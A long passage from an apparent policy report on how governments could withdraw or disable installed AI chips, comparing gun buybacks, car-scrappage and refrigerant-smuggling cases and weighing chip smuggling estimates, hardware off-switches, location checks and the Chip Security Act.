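Universities and start-ups with tens or hundreds of chips look more like New Zealand's gun dealers. The country had only 517 licensed dealers, all known to the police, but 144 of their claims were still open almost two months after the buyback ended. Many small dealers had poor stock records, and the police had to handle each case separately. A chip programme would probably face similar delays, as well as requests for exemptions like the 1,750 applications New Zealand received from pest controllers, collectors and others who wanted to keep their guns.

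Universities and start-ups would still have strong reasons to comply. Universities depend on public money, start-ups need investors, and both could continue much of their work on rented computers. But a hundred H100s cost about $3 million at 2025 prices, so few owners would give them up without compensation. If manufacturers and resellers provided good sales records, compliance could plausibly approach the 95% that New Zealand achieved with its listed guns. It would be lower for chips that had passed through several resellers.

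Individuals would be the hardest to reach, but the draft agreement's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would exempt nearly all of them. If a government lowered the limit far enough to cover single chips, it would face the same problems as with unregistered guns, because it would have no reliable count of the chips and many owners would have bought them second-hand.

Even high compliance could leave a dangerous amount of computing capacity. If owners surrendered 95% of the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to stay untraced, the remaining 50,000 could supply 50 sites with 1,000 each. Each site could complete a forbidden training run in 12 days. At 40% compliance, the low estimate for Australia, the remainder could supply 600 such sites.

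### Where guns and chips differ

These calculations assume that somebody gathers the remaining chips. Scattered owners who keep their chips are less dangerous than those who keep guns, because a single H100 would need 32 years to reach the draft agreement's training limit, while a single gun can kill. This holds as long as the authorities can stop anyone from buying up the chips or linking them over the internet.

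Guns also have a political meaning that chips mostly lack. Some owners had inherited theirs, and many saw the bans as an attack on a way of life. Membership of Australia's largest shooters' association rose from 42,000 in April 1996 to about 115,000 in early 2002, partly because joining helped people qualify for a licence. Most owners of AI chips want the computing and would probably accept another way to get it. But they might organize if a government came to collect their computers, and Montana passed a law protecting a "right to compute" in 2025.

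A hidden gun can still work decades later without any outside supply, but AI chips need electricity whenever they run. A cluster of 16 H100-equivalents would have to run for two years to break the training limit, which would leave a long record with the electricity company. Its electricity use alone would not expose the owner, but investigators could check the record if a sales record or a tip-off led them to the address.

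## Where does withdrawn equipment go?

When a government bans equipment or pays people to scrap it, the equipment loses value to its legal owner but still works. A traded-in car still runs, and a buyer in another country may pay well for it. If the ban makes the equipment scarcer, its price abroad can rise. The gap between its value to the legal owner and its price abroad drives leakage, as when bitcoin miners shipped their machines out of China in 2021. The amount of leakage also depends on what officials do to the equipment before it leaves their supervision.

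### Two car-scrapping schemes

During the 2009 recession, the American and German governments both paid drivers to replace old cars with new ones, on condition that the old cars were scrapped.

| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 677,842 | About 2 million |
| Money | $2.85 billion | €5 billion |
| Payment per car | $3,500 or $4,500 | €2,500 |
| Duration | 30 days of claims | Eight to nine months |
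| Old car's engine | Destroyed by the dealer | Usually intact on arrival at the scrapyard |

The American programme, Cash for Clunkers, accepted claims from 27 July to 25 August. Demand used up the first $1 billion within days, and Congress added $2 billion. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ran it through 18,908 dealers, according to its *Consumer Assistance to Recycle and Save Act of 2009* (2009).

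Before writing the rules, NHTSA spoke to officials who had run similar schemes in Germany, Texas and California, and came away very concerned that people would keep using the old cars. It therefore required dealers to destroy each engine by replacing the oil with a sodium silicate solution and running the engine briefly. Industry officials interviewed for GAO's *Auto Industry* (2010), an audit for Congress, said the engine and drive train generally make up 60–65% of a salvaged car's value. Destroying the engine therefore makes a car worth much less to an exporter.

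At first, dealers had to destroy the engine before they applied for payment. This rule was relaxed in August because a dealer whose claim failed would have been left with a ruined car and no payment. NHTSA's *Requirements and Procedures for Consumer Assistance to Recycle and Save Program* let dealers wait until seven days after payment, but they had to keep the car on their own property until the engine was destroyed. The American safeguard therefore relied more on custody of the car than on the order of the paperwork, and inspectors could check that no car had left early.

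Dealers also had to mark the ownership papers "Junk Automobile", and scrapyards had to report each car's identification number to a national database. These steps worked less well. *Consumer Assistance to Recycle and Save Program* (2010), an audit by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, found that 7 of the 22 scrapyards visited had not reported to the database as required, and that one that had received 357 cars did not know the database existed. Only 15 states used the database fully. The auditors also found more than 23,000 invalid identification numbers, mostly typing errors by dealers. From a sample of 393 claims, they estimated that almost 97% met the program's basic eligibility rules. The other 3%, worth about $94 million, lacked some of the required documents.

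NHTSA would therefore have struggled to prove that scrapyards had crushed every car, yet little fraud came to light. The auditors' hotline received about 4,200 contacts about the programme, of which 23 involved possible fraud. F&I and Showroom, a trade magazine, later reported ten notices of violation and $71,500 in penalties. Poor tracking would have hidden some resales, so these small numbers don't prove that resales were rare. But there was little profit in reselling a car that needed a new engine. When scrapyards asked for more time to crush the cars, NHTSA reasoned that the dead engines and flagged identification numbers had already removed much of the risk.

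Germany paid €2,500 to drivers who scrapped a car at least nine years old and bought a new or nearly new one. To claim the money, a driver had to show a certificate that a dismantler had taken the old car. The government told the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, that the certificate recorded the date of the handover but not when the car was destroyed. The state therefore paid the driver without proof of destruction, and the dismantler was left with a car that still worked.

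Many dismantlers also had an incentive to sell the cars instead of scrapping them. Scrap metal prices were low that year, and many yards had more cars than they could handle. The head of the scrap industry's association said in Deutsche Welle's *Cars to Africa* (2009) that he blindly trusted 80% of the 1,400 registered firms, or all but about 280. He had met a buyer at one yard who was offering up to €2,500 for any car from the scheme.

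In August 2009 a German police association estimated that at least 50,000 cars meant for scrap, about 2.5% of those in the scrappage scheme, had left the country illegally since January. The estimate is weak because its author adapted criteria normally used for estimating drug trafficking, and the firmest evidence in the report was nearly 50 cases that customs had found in Hamburg. Officials there could open only a few of the containers passing through, so the true number was surely above 50, but nothing published shows whether it was near 50,000.

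Waste statistics don't settle the question either. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, reported in *Altfahrzeug-Verwertungsquoten in Deutschland im Jahr 2009* (2011) that dismantlers took in 1,778,593 cars in 2009, about four times the usual number. Most of the cars in the scheme evidently reached a dismantler. However, the figures come from the dismantlers' own returns, so a yard that accepted a car and then sold it could still have counted it. The total is also about 220,000 short of the scheme's two million, but drivers had until July 2010 to submit proof of scrapping, so some cars may have arrived after the end of the year.

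The government had already changed the rules in March 2009 to prevent misuse, and some of the exports may have happened before that. The recyclers' association, bvse, still wanted tighter checks. Its *10 Punkte Papier* (2020) proposed that only certified dismantlers issue certificates, and that the paying agency verify this before releasing any money.

Neither country measured leakage well, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Germany also had buyers nearby in eastern Europe, while most of the American trade-ins were fuel-inefficient trucks and SUVs with an average age of 14 years. Still, German dismantlers could get a good price by breaking the rules, which American dismantlers mostly couldn't do.

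### Smuggled refrigerants

A price gap can last for years if some countries keep producing what others have banned. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are ozone-damaging gases once used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Industrialised countries agreed to stop making nearly all CFCs by the end of 1995, but owners could keep equipment that needed them. Developing countries had until 2010, and Russia missed its deadline and kept making them until 2000.

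In the mid-1990s the CFC used in car air conditioners cost roughly $2 a kilogram abroad. The American tax on it was about $12 a kilogram in 1995, and mechanics often paid more than $20 in total. Much of the smuggled gas came from Russia through western European ports to Florida. Later, Chinese and Indian gas also entered through Mexico. By rough estimates, smugglers brought 10,000 tonnes a year or more into the United States, and the worldwide illegal trade was between about 16,000 and 38,000 tonnes. Customs officials in Miami ranked CFCs second to drugs among smuggled goods by value.

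American agencies set up a joint task force in Florida in 1994, and courts later convicted dozens of people and companies. One shipping manager received nearly five years in prison in a case involving about 4,000 tons of gas. The convictions presumably discouraged some smugglers, but the trade also lost its suppliers and customers. Foreign governments helped pay for Russia to close its CFC factories, and an international fund later paid China and India to close theirs. From 2000, countries that had ratified an amendment to the ozone treaty had to license imports and exports, which let officials compare records between countries. Meanwhile, drivers scrapped their old cars or converted the air conditioners to a different gas.

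Europe has had the same smuggling problem with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs but warm the climate. The EU has been cutting the legal supply since 2015, and prices rose several-fold when it made a large cut in 2018. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a London campaign group, compared customs records with import quotas and estimated that illegal imports in 2018 equalled about 16% of the quota. Chemical producers, who lose sales to smugglers, put them at up to a third. In 2021 the agency raised its estimate to 20–30% of the legal trade. The EU's 2024 law on these gases requires member states to set maximum fines of at least five times the gas's market value.

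Refrigerants leak, so owners have to keep buying more, whereas a smuggled AI chip works for years after a single delivery. But the conditions that sustained refrigerant smuggling, legal supply in one country and high prices in another, already exist for chips.

### How many AI chips reach China illegally

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be roughly a third of China's AI computing capacity.

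Epoch AI combined two methods to estimate chip smuggling. The first starts with alleged diversions from the legal supply chain, drawn from indictments and press investigations, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Researchers reduced this total to allow for false claims and chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for undiscovered cases. They assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered, but considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The one-quarter figure is an informed guess, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

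For the second method, the researchers multiplied the number of dealers selling restricted chips in China by the number of chips each sells. Journalists had found between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024, some selling dozens of chips a month and others thousands at a time. The researchers then added an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers.

| Estimate | Period | Middle estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
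| CNAS | 2024 only | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, from diverted chips | To end of 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from dealers in China | To end of 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

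These estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. The newsletter ChinaTalk based its figure on CNAS's, and Epoch AI's count of dealers follows CNAS's method. Epoch AI's two calculations probably count some of the same chips. For part of its evidence, CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS called these data patchy and likely unreliable, since sellers can advertise chips they don't have.

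Trade records provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the largest American prosecution. Other explanations are possible, because two countries' trade figures seldom match exactly, but bookkeeping differences are unlikely to explain a sixfold gap.

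According to Epoch AI's median estimates, the number of AI chips smuggled into China rose by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2025. Their total computing capacity grew faster, tripling, because smugglers moved to newer models. Tighter export rules probably contributed to the increase in smuggling. In April 2025 the United States restricted exports of even the slower H20, and the Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of smuggled AI chips entered China over roughly the next three months.

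Most of these chips were new, so the estimates don't measure how many old chips would leak from a retirement. They do show that buyers, brokers and routes already exist. A retirement might give those buyers and brokers a much larger supply of used chips.

### Prosecutions and seizures

The largest case so far became public in March 2026, when prosecutors charged three people who worked for the server maker Super Micro with diverting $2.5 billion of servers (Choudhury 2026, *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*). Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly describes only $510 million of servers arriving in China, although other passages suggest that at least half of the total did.

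The other very large case is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia's records of Megaspeed's sites accounted for only about 86,000 of them. The gap of about 50,000 doesn't prove that the chips went to China, but on 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed an indictment alleging that a Chinese electronics executive had diverted Nvidia servers there on Megaspeed's behalf, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). The same day, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against three people.

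The allegations about Super Micro and Megaspeed together account for almost 90% of the capacity in Epoch AI's list. If the Megaspeed chips turned out to be somewhere else, the documented total would fall by about 40%.

Other cases are smaller. Singapore charged three men with fraud in early 2025 over servers worth about $390 million. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that the Texan company Hao Global and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million of chips. The plea deal covers 1,776 H100s that are believed to have reached China. They would have cost about $53 million, so some of the $160 million of chips probably never got there. In October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of a Californian company accused of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling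 More Than $300 Million* (2026).

Governments have recovered very little of this equipment. There appears to be no public total for seizures, but the investigation that included Hao Global had seized just over $50 million in Nvidia equipment and cash by the time prosecutors announced it. At the average price in the Super Micro case, about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, Epoch AI's median flow would be worth nearly $12 billion. The $50 million is less than half a percent of that, and even if total seizures were ten times as large, they would be under 5%. Prosecutors usually find out about a shipment long after it has gone, so they can punish the seller, but the chips keep running.

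### What an owner could gain by selling

Two deals in Epoch AI's database suggest that a chip sells for around $50,000 on the black market, compared with a legal price of $25,000 to $37,500. In one deal, buyers paid $103 million for about 2,000 chips that would normally cost $50 million. In the other, they paid $230 million for 4,800 chips that would normally cost $180 million.

Suppose a government offered owners $30,000 for each H100, roughly its price in 2025. Renting one out brought in about $2 an hour that year. For the table, we assume that a customer uses the chip 70% of the time and that electricity and hosting cost $2,000 a year.

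| What the owner does | Return per H100 |
|---|---|
| Surrenders it | $30,000 |
| Sells it on the black market | About $50,000, shared with brokers |
| Rents it out at $2 an hour | About $10,000 a year |
| Rents it out at $4 an hour, after a shortage | About $22,500 a year |

At the 2025 rental price, the payment equals about three years of income, and many owners would probably accept it. If a retirement doubled the rent in countries that hadn't joined, an owner who moved the chip to one of them could earn the same amount in 16 months.

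Selling on the black market is more tempting. An owner of 1,000 chips could make $20 million more there than by surrendering them at the legal price. Whether that is worth the risk depends on the chance of detection and the size of the fine. If investigators caught a quarter of sellers and confiscated the proceeds, selling would still bring in an average of $37,500 per chip before any fine. The fine would have to exceed $30,000 per chip to make surrender more profitable. If investigators caught only a tenth of sellers, it would have to exceed $150,000 per chip, five times the legal price.

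This calculation leaves out prison, which would deter most executives, and assumes that the owner keeps the whole $50,000. If brokers took half of the mark-up and a quarter of sales were detected, an owner would make about as much on average by surrendering a chip as by selling it, even without a fine. H100s are also older now than they were in the recorded deals and may sell for less. A government could instead match the black-market price, but then anyone could buy chips for $30,000 and surrender them for $50,000. To prevent this, it would have to pay only for chips already registered when it announced the offer.

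### Keeping chips from leaking

Disabling equipment before it leaves the owner's site has the best evidence behind it, because it removes both the opportunity to divert the equipment and the profit from diverting it. The American car scheme lost track of some paperwork without much visible harm, whereas the German one depended on every dismantler being honest. For chips, inspectors could confirm that a chip qualifies for payment, disable it in the data centre and only then release the money. This order would also avoid the rejected claims that American car dealers faced. Disabling chips wouldn't help with monitored relocation, however, since the owner is supposed to get a working chip at the other end.

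Withdrawn chips that still work need serial numbers and an unbroken chain of custody. Comparing import figures with the equipment at Megaspeed's sites revealed the gap there, and inspectors could make the same comparison chip by chip. They would need to scan the serial numbers, because American car dealers made many errors when typing numbers by hand. They would also need to visit more than once, because prosecutors allege that the Super Micro defendants deceived an American inspector. Someone also has to remain responsible for the chips while they are being moved, which is the stage at which German officials lost track of cars. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* recommends requiring suppliers to know who their customers are, which would help identify who holds a chip after it changes hands.

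Even good records can't stop a trade that the destination country permits. Selling restricted AI chips is legal within China, so American prosecutors can reach the exporters and brokers but not most of the buyers. CFC smuggling became much harder once the producing countries closed their factories and licensed their trade. If China took part in a retirement, it could shut down the dealers that now advertise openly, and its customs records would show which shipments its trading partners had missed. Any country that didn't take part would then become the obvious place to send chips.

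## Can installed equipment be put out of use without collecting it?

A government can sometimes put equipment out of use without taking it from its owner, either by withdrawing something it needs or by having the manufacturer change the software so that the equipment stops working. Both methods avoid the transport and storage during which equipment tends to go missing, and officials may not need a list of owners. Britain used the first method on gas appliances, and the United States used it on analogue television sets. Samsung used the second on a phone model prone to catching fire.

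### Britain's change of gas

Until the late 1960s most British gas customers burned town gas, which gasworks made from coal or oil. After companies found natural gas under the North Sea in 1965, the state-owned gas industry decided to switch the whole country to it. Natural gas has about twice as much energy per cubic metre as town gas and burns with a slower flame, so a burner built for one can't safely burn the other. Between 1967 and 1977, crews converted roughly 40 million appliances for about 14 million customers, nearly all of them households. The work cost a little under £600 million at the prices of the time, or about £40 per customer. The industry also had to write off its gasworks.

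The crews converted one small district at a time. Weeks beforehand, a surveyor visited each home and listed its appliances so that the right parts would be ready. On conversion day, engineers cut the district off from the rest of the network, turned off the gas at each home and replaced the town gas in the mains with natural gas. They went from house to house fitting new jets and burners, usually starting with the cooker so that the family could eat that evening. Other appliances could take several more days. At the peak, crews converted more than two million customers a year.

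Customers paid nothing for the conversion. Crews couldn't convert some of the oldest appliances, and the gas boards offered discounts on new ones. Many homes needed a second visit because a burner had been badly adjusted. The gas stayed off in each home until somebody let the crew in.

### The end of analogue television

The United States ended full-power analogue broadcasting on 12 June 2009, mainly to free radio spectrum for other uses. Homes with cable or satellite service were mostly unaffected. Households with an aerial and an old set needed a converter box, which typically cost $40 to $80. The government offered each household up to two $40 coupons. People used nearly 35 million of the roughly 64 million coupons sent out, so the coupons themselves cost about $1.4 billion.

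The switch was originally set for 17 February. In early January the coupon programme reached its spending limit and began putting applicants on a waiting list, although many of the coupons already sent would expire unused. That month the ratings company Nielsen estimated that 6.5 million households (5.7%) were completely unready. Congress postponed the switch by four months and provided up to $650 million more.

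Nielsen counted about 2.5 million unready households (2.2%) just after the June switch, but well under a million by the end of August. The FCC took more than 300,000 calls on the day of the switch. Nearly a third were about how to work the converter box, and operators solved most of those by telling the caller to scan for channels again. Unready households were more likely to be poor, and many of the people who struggled were elderly. The FCC paid local organisations to send someone to install the box for them.

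### Why almost everyone complied

Households that ignored Britain's gas conversion or America's television switch were left with cookers that didn't heat or televisions with no picture, whereas a gun owner who ignores a ban still has a working gun. The households couldn't get the old gas or broadcast signal from anyone else. Officials therefore didn't have to search for holdouts, and people who had fallen behind usually came forward themselves.

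Both governments also made sure people could get a substitute. In Britain the crew brought it to the house. The American programme relied on people to order a coupon, buy a box and connect it, which was much cheaper per household but left more households unready on the day of the switch. Withdrawing the supply guaranteed that the old equipment would stop working, but the last households got a working replacement only after someone visited them.

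Nobody collected the old television sets or needed to, because they did no harm without a signal. But an idle AI chip can run again wherever there is electricity. The government could end the analogue signal without affecting anything else because it was useful only for television, whereas AI chips run on the same electricity as hospitals and homes.

### Phones that stopped charging

Samsung released the Galaxy Note 7 in August 2016 and began recalling it two weeks later because the batteries could catch fire. When replacement phones caught fire too, the company ended production in October and recalled every unit, about 3 million worldwide, including 1.9 million in the United States. Owners received a refund or another phone.

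By early December, American owners had returned 93% of the phones, leaving roughly 130,000. Samsung then announced an update that would stop the remaining phones from charging. Verizon, the largest American mobile carrier, at first refused to send it out, saying that some customers would have no working phone in an emergency during the Christmas holidays. T-Mobile sent the update on 27 December, and Verizon followed on 5 January. Thousands of Verizon customers were still using the phone after that, and the company began redirecting their outgoing calls, except emergency ones, to its customer service line.

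Samsung reported in January 2017 that owners had returned 96% of the phones worldwide. The update contributed little to that figure, because most people had already exchanged their phones for money or a replacement. It was meant to reach the last few per cent, and it needed the carriers' help and a phone that regularly connected to a network.

Software limits are harder to maintain when owners want to remove them. Nvidia limited cryptocurrency mining on its consumer GPUs, but developers of mining software had completely defeated the limit by May 2022.

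### What AI chips need, and who controls it

| What the chip needs | Who controls it | Effect of withdrawing it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Utilities and grid operators, or the owner where the site has its own power plant | Chips stop at once, or when backup fuel runs out |
| Cooling | The owner, and at some sites the water company | Chips overheat and shut down within minutes |
| Drivers and firmware | The chip's designer | Little at first, because installed copies keep working |
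| Repairs and spare parts | Designers, server makers and independent workshops | The cluster shrinks slowly as parts fail |
| Links between chips | The owner, who has already bought the cables and switches | Large training runs become impossible, but small jobs continue |
| Links to the outside world | Telecom operators | Remote customers lose access, but training can continue |

Electricity is the only item on this list that an outsider can cut off quickly and with full effect, as China did to its bitcoin mines. Cutting it off works best at large sites, which often have a dedicated grid connection. At a small site, the utility can't disconnect the AI chips without disconnecting everything else in the building. Most data centres also have diesel generators with enough fuel for a day or two, and some AI companies, including xAI in Memphis, have installed their own gas turbines, so a government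 would have to cut off the fuel as well or send someone to the site.

Withholding new drivers, the software that lets a computer use the chip, would not disable installed chips, because existing copies would keep working. It would mainly inconvenience owners who want the latest AI software, and a group determined to finish one forbidden training run could do without the new versions. Few companies write drivers, so governments would have few suppliers to restrict, but a chip's designer may also be its owner. Google writes the software for its own TPUs, so no outside supplier could cut it off.

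Designers don't fully control repairs either. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in China were repairing Nvidia chips that the United States doesn't allow Nvidia to sell there. One of them repaired up to 500 a month.

Chip designers have a strong hold over customers who want to buy more chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software to show where their chips are (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). An earlier Tom's Hardware report, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, described Nvidia making participation a condition of official partner status. A company that expects to order again has a good reason to agree, but a smuggler or a state that can no longer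 buy from Nvidia does not.

The programme is still small. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence covers a little over 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is about half a percent of the roughly 20 million AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Nvidia gave no start date for the new requirement. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. Checks that accurate can distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not Singapore from the Malaysian city just across the strait, or one data centre from another in the same town.

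### Why owners can decline an update

Samsung and the carriers could send an update directly to each phone, but in a data centre the owner's staff decide which firmware to install and when. They often test a new version for weeks before installing it, because a faulty one could stop thousands of chips. Some sites have no internet connection. A chip with old firmware keeps working, so an owner who doesn't want a new restriction can leave the old version in place.

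A government could order large cloud companies to install an update and check that they had done so. Most would probably obey, since they have a lot to lose and their chips are easy to find. But inspectors who can reach those chips could also monitor them or turn them off directly. The update would be most useful where there are no inspectors, but owners there could ignore it.

Designers could make refusal harder by building chips that stop unless someone keeps renewing their permission to run. The earlier of James Petrie's two proposals for doing this is a firmware off-switch that uses the security hardware already in some chips. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) calls it the fastest way to get a hardware-backed off-switch, but warns that a skilled attacker with physical access might defeat it at a single weak point. The firmware could be added to chips already sold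 if their owners installed it.

### A switch throughout the chip

The later version is for future chips. It would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block would perform a simple but essential task, such as adding numbers or routing data, only while it had permission. The process has five steps.

1. When the chip powers on, each block's usage allowance is zero, and the block generates a random 128-bit number.
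2. The chip's owner sends these numbers to an authoriser, for example a national regulator.
3. The authoriser signs each number with a secret key and sends it back as a licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into its own circuits, then increases its allowance.
5. Every operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops working.

The chip therefore stops by default. Petrie chose this arrangement because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is offline in an unknown place. The random numbers prevent an owner from reusing an old licence. If a million chips each had 10,000 blocks, and each block received two licences a day, the authoriser would issue about 36 trillion licences in five years. The chance that a new number would match any earlier one would be about 1 in 10^25.

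The blocks would take up little room. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them, and repeat this on every chip. Petrie is mainly concerned with a secret project that has about $1 billion to spend and at least 10,000 chips to unlock. A state working openly on chips in its possession would be harder to defend against, since it may have helped to design or manufacture them.

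Petrie also suggests including blocks that would stay secure after a breakthrough in code-breaking. One type stores 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must contain 50 of them, which the block picks at random. After 100 licences, about five years' worth, an eavesdropper would know at most half of the secret bits. To fake the next licence, they would have to guess about 25 bits, which have some 34 million possible combinations. Trying them all at one guess a second would take about a year.

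This would not help with chips already in use, because the blocks and the public key are part of the circuits and cannot be added later. It would also need the leading designers' cooperation and several years of development. Each renewal would send about 10 kilobytes out of the chip, which could worry owners who keep their data centres offline for security. Petrie leaves open who would grant the licences, but suggests that several countries could share the power so that none could authorise a chip alone.

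For existing chips, the nearest equivalent is the add-on device that Scher and Thiergart proposed, and a technician would have to attach one to every chip.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the US bill closest to passing, would require checks on where chips are but would not turn any off. Bill Foster, a congressman and former chip designer, introduced it in the House with seven colleagues in May 2025. He originally wanted rules that would also stop unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft bill avoided any suggestion of mandatory kill switches, left out consumer hardware and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process.

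The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the bill in March 2026. In July, Congress moved to add it and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the plan (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the three bills in the package (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress had not voted on the package by then. An advocate of AI safety legislation told Marketplace that there was as much as a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

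The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that are "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred" (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The requirement would therefore apply only to chips that cross a border or change hands abroad. It appears to cover a used chip that one Malaysian company sells to another in Malaysia. It does not cover chips that stay with their present owners abroad or chips that stay in the United States, where most of the world's capacity is, so the bill could not be used to retire most of the installed base.

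The deadlines are also long. If the bill became law this December, the basic requirement might not take effect until December 2027. The Commerce Department would have until the end of 2028 to assess stronger mechanisms and, if it chose to require them, up to two more years to do so. Rehman, who has no legal training and supports the bill, complains about the delay to the basic requirement, for which the original draft allowed only 180 days. She also objects that audits need only be "periodic", so an owner warned of an audit could move chips before the auditors arrived.

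The department could choose between inspections, statements from companies and automatic location checks. In an automatic check, a server at a known location sends a message to the chip, and the chip signs a reply with its secret key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the reply arrives within two thousandths of a second of the message being sent, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer without stealing the key.

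The method could work on chips already in use. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* describes a prototype for the H100 that a small team of engineers built in a few weeks with readily available software. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank, that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. The scheme would also need 100 to 500 servers around the world at about $25,000 each per year, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. These costs are very small compared with the price of the chips, so they are a poor reason to leave existing chips out. Getting owners to install the software and answer the messages is still the harder problem.

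The industry says publicly that the technology isn't ready, and in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements potentially infeasible. But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment. Two weeks later, Nvidia decided to require location checks from some of its own customers, which makes the claim of infeasibility hard to maintain.

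### The dispute over kill switches

In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained tracking or remote shutdown features. Nvidia replied in a blog post the following week that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors and never should. The company argued that a hidden control in hardware is a permanent weakness, because criminals or hostile states could discover it and turn off computers that hospitals and other essential services depend on. It said that remotely locking or erasing a phone is different, because the owner chooses to use that feature and can switch it off. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in opposing kill switches, since foreign customers may avoid a chip that the US government could disable.

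Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that they haven't proposed a kill switch or a backdoor. As Transformer points out, a location check needs neither. The chip proves its identity and reveals roughly how far away it is, without exposing the data it is processing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, adds that chips already report their temperature and power use, and that Nvidia itself has called software-based location checks technically feasible.

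The critics have the better case on location checks, but their reply doesn't cover the off-switches that Petrie proposes, which would let an outsider stop a chip. Petrie acknowledges that a flaw in the security blocks could stop legitimate work, and that chips would be permanently useless if someone destroyed every copy of the authoriser's keys. He suggests keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and issuing licences that last for days so that a broken connection wouldn't stop the chips immediately. These measures would make a disaster less likely, but they can't remove the outsider's power to stop a chip, which Nvidia calls a vulnerability, because the design relies on that power to let a government stop a stolen chip.

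The risk of losing customers is harder to judge. If the United States alone required off-switches, some buyers would presumably buy from Huawei instead, although its chips are slower and scarce. Buyers would have no other supplier if China required off-switches too.

### Switched off, locked or destroyed

A government can turn chips off quickly and reverse the decision if it turns out to be wrong, so this is easier to agree to than the alternatives. But the owner can also turn them back on. If the building, wiring and cooling are intact, a data centre can be running again within hours or days.

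The largest clusters could complete a forbidden training run within hours of a restart. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents would need 12 days, so a weekly visit might be enough. At a site with 100,000, someone would have to watch the power supply continuously or remove enough equipment that a restart would take weeks. For example, crews could remove the chips' connecting cables and switches and store them elsewhere. The chips would be left intact, but the owner could not use them together until replacement parts arrived.

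A chip locked by Petrie's security blocks would stay useless even after someone reconnected the power, because its allowance starts at zero. It would still be worth stealing for anyone who expected to obtain the keys or find a flaw in the design.

Disabled equipment can also return to use legally. In July 2017 Samsung sold about 400,000 phones in South Korea that it had built from unused Note 7s and their parts, with smaller batteries. Owners of idle AI chips worth billions of dollars would have a much stronger incentive than Samsung had to keep their equipment in good condition. Only physical damage, like the ruined engines in the American car-scrapping scheme, prevents reuse, but it also prevents the government from turning the chips back on.

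## Could governments regulate only new chips and let the old ones wear out?

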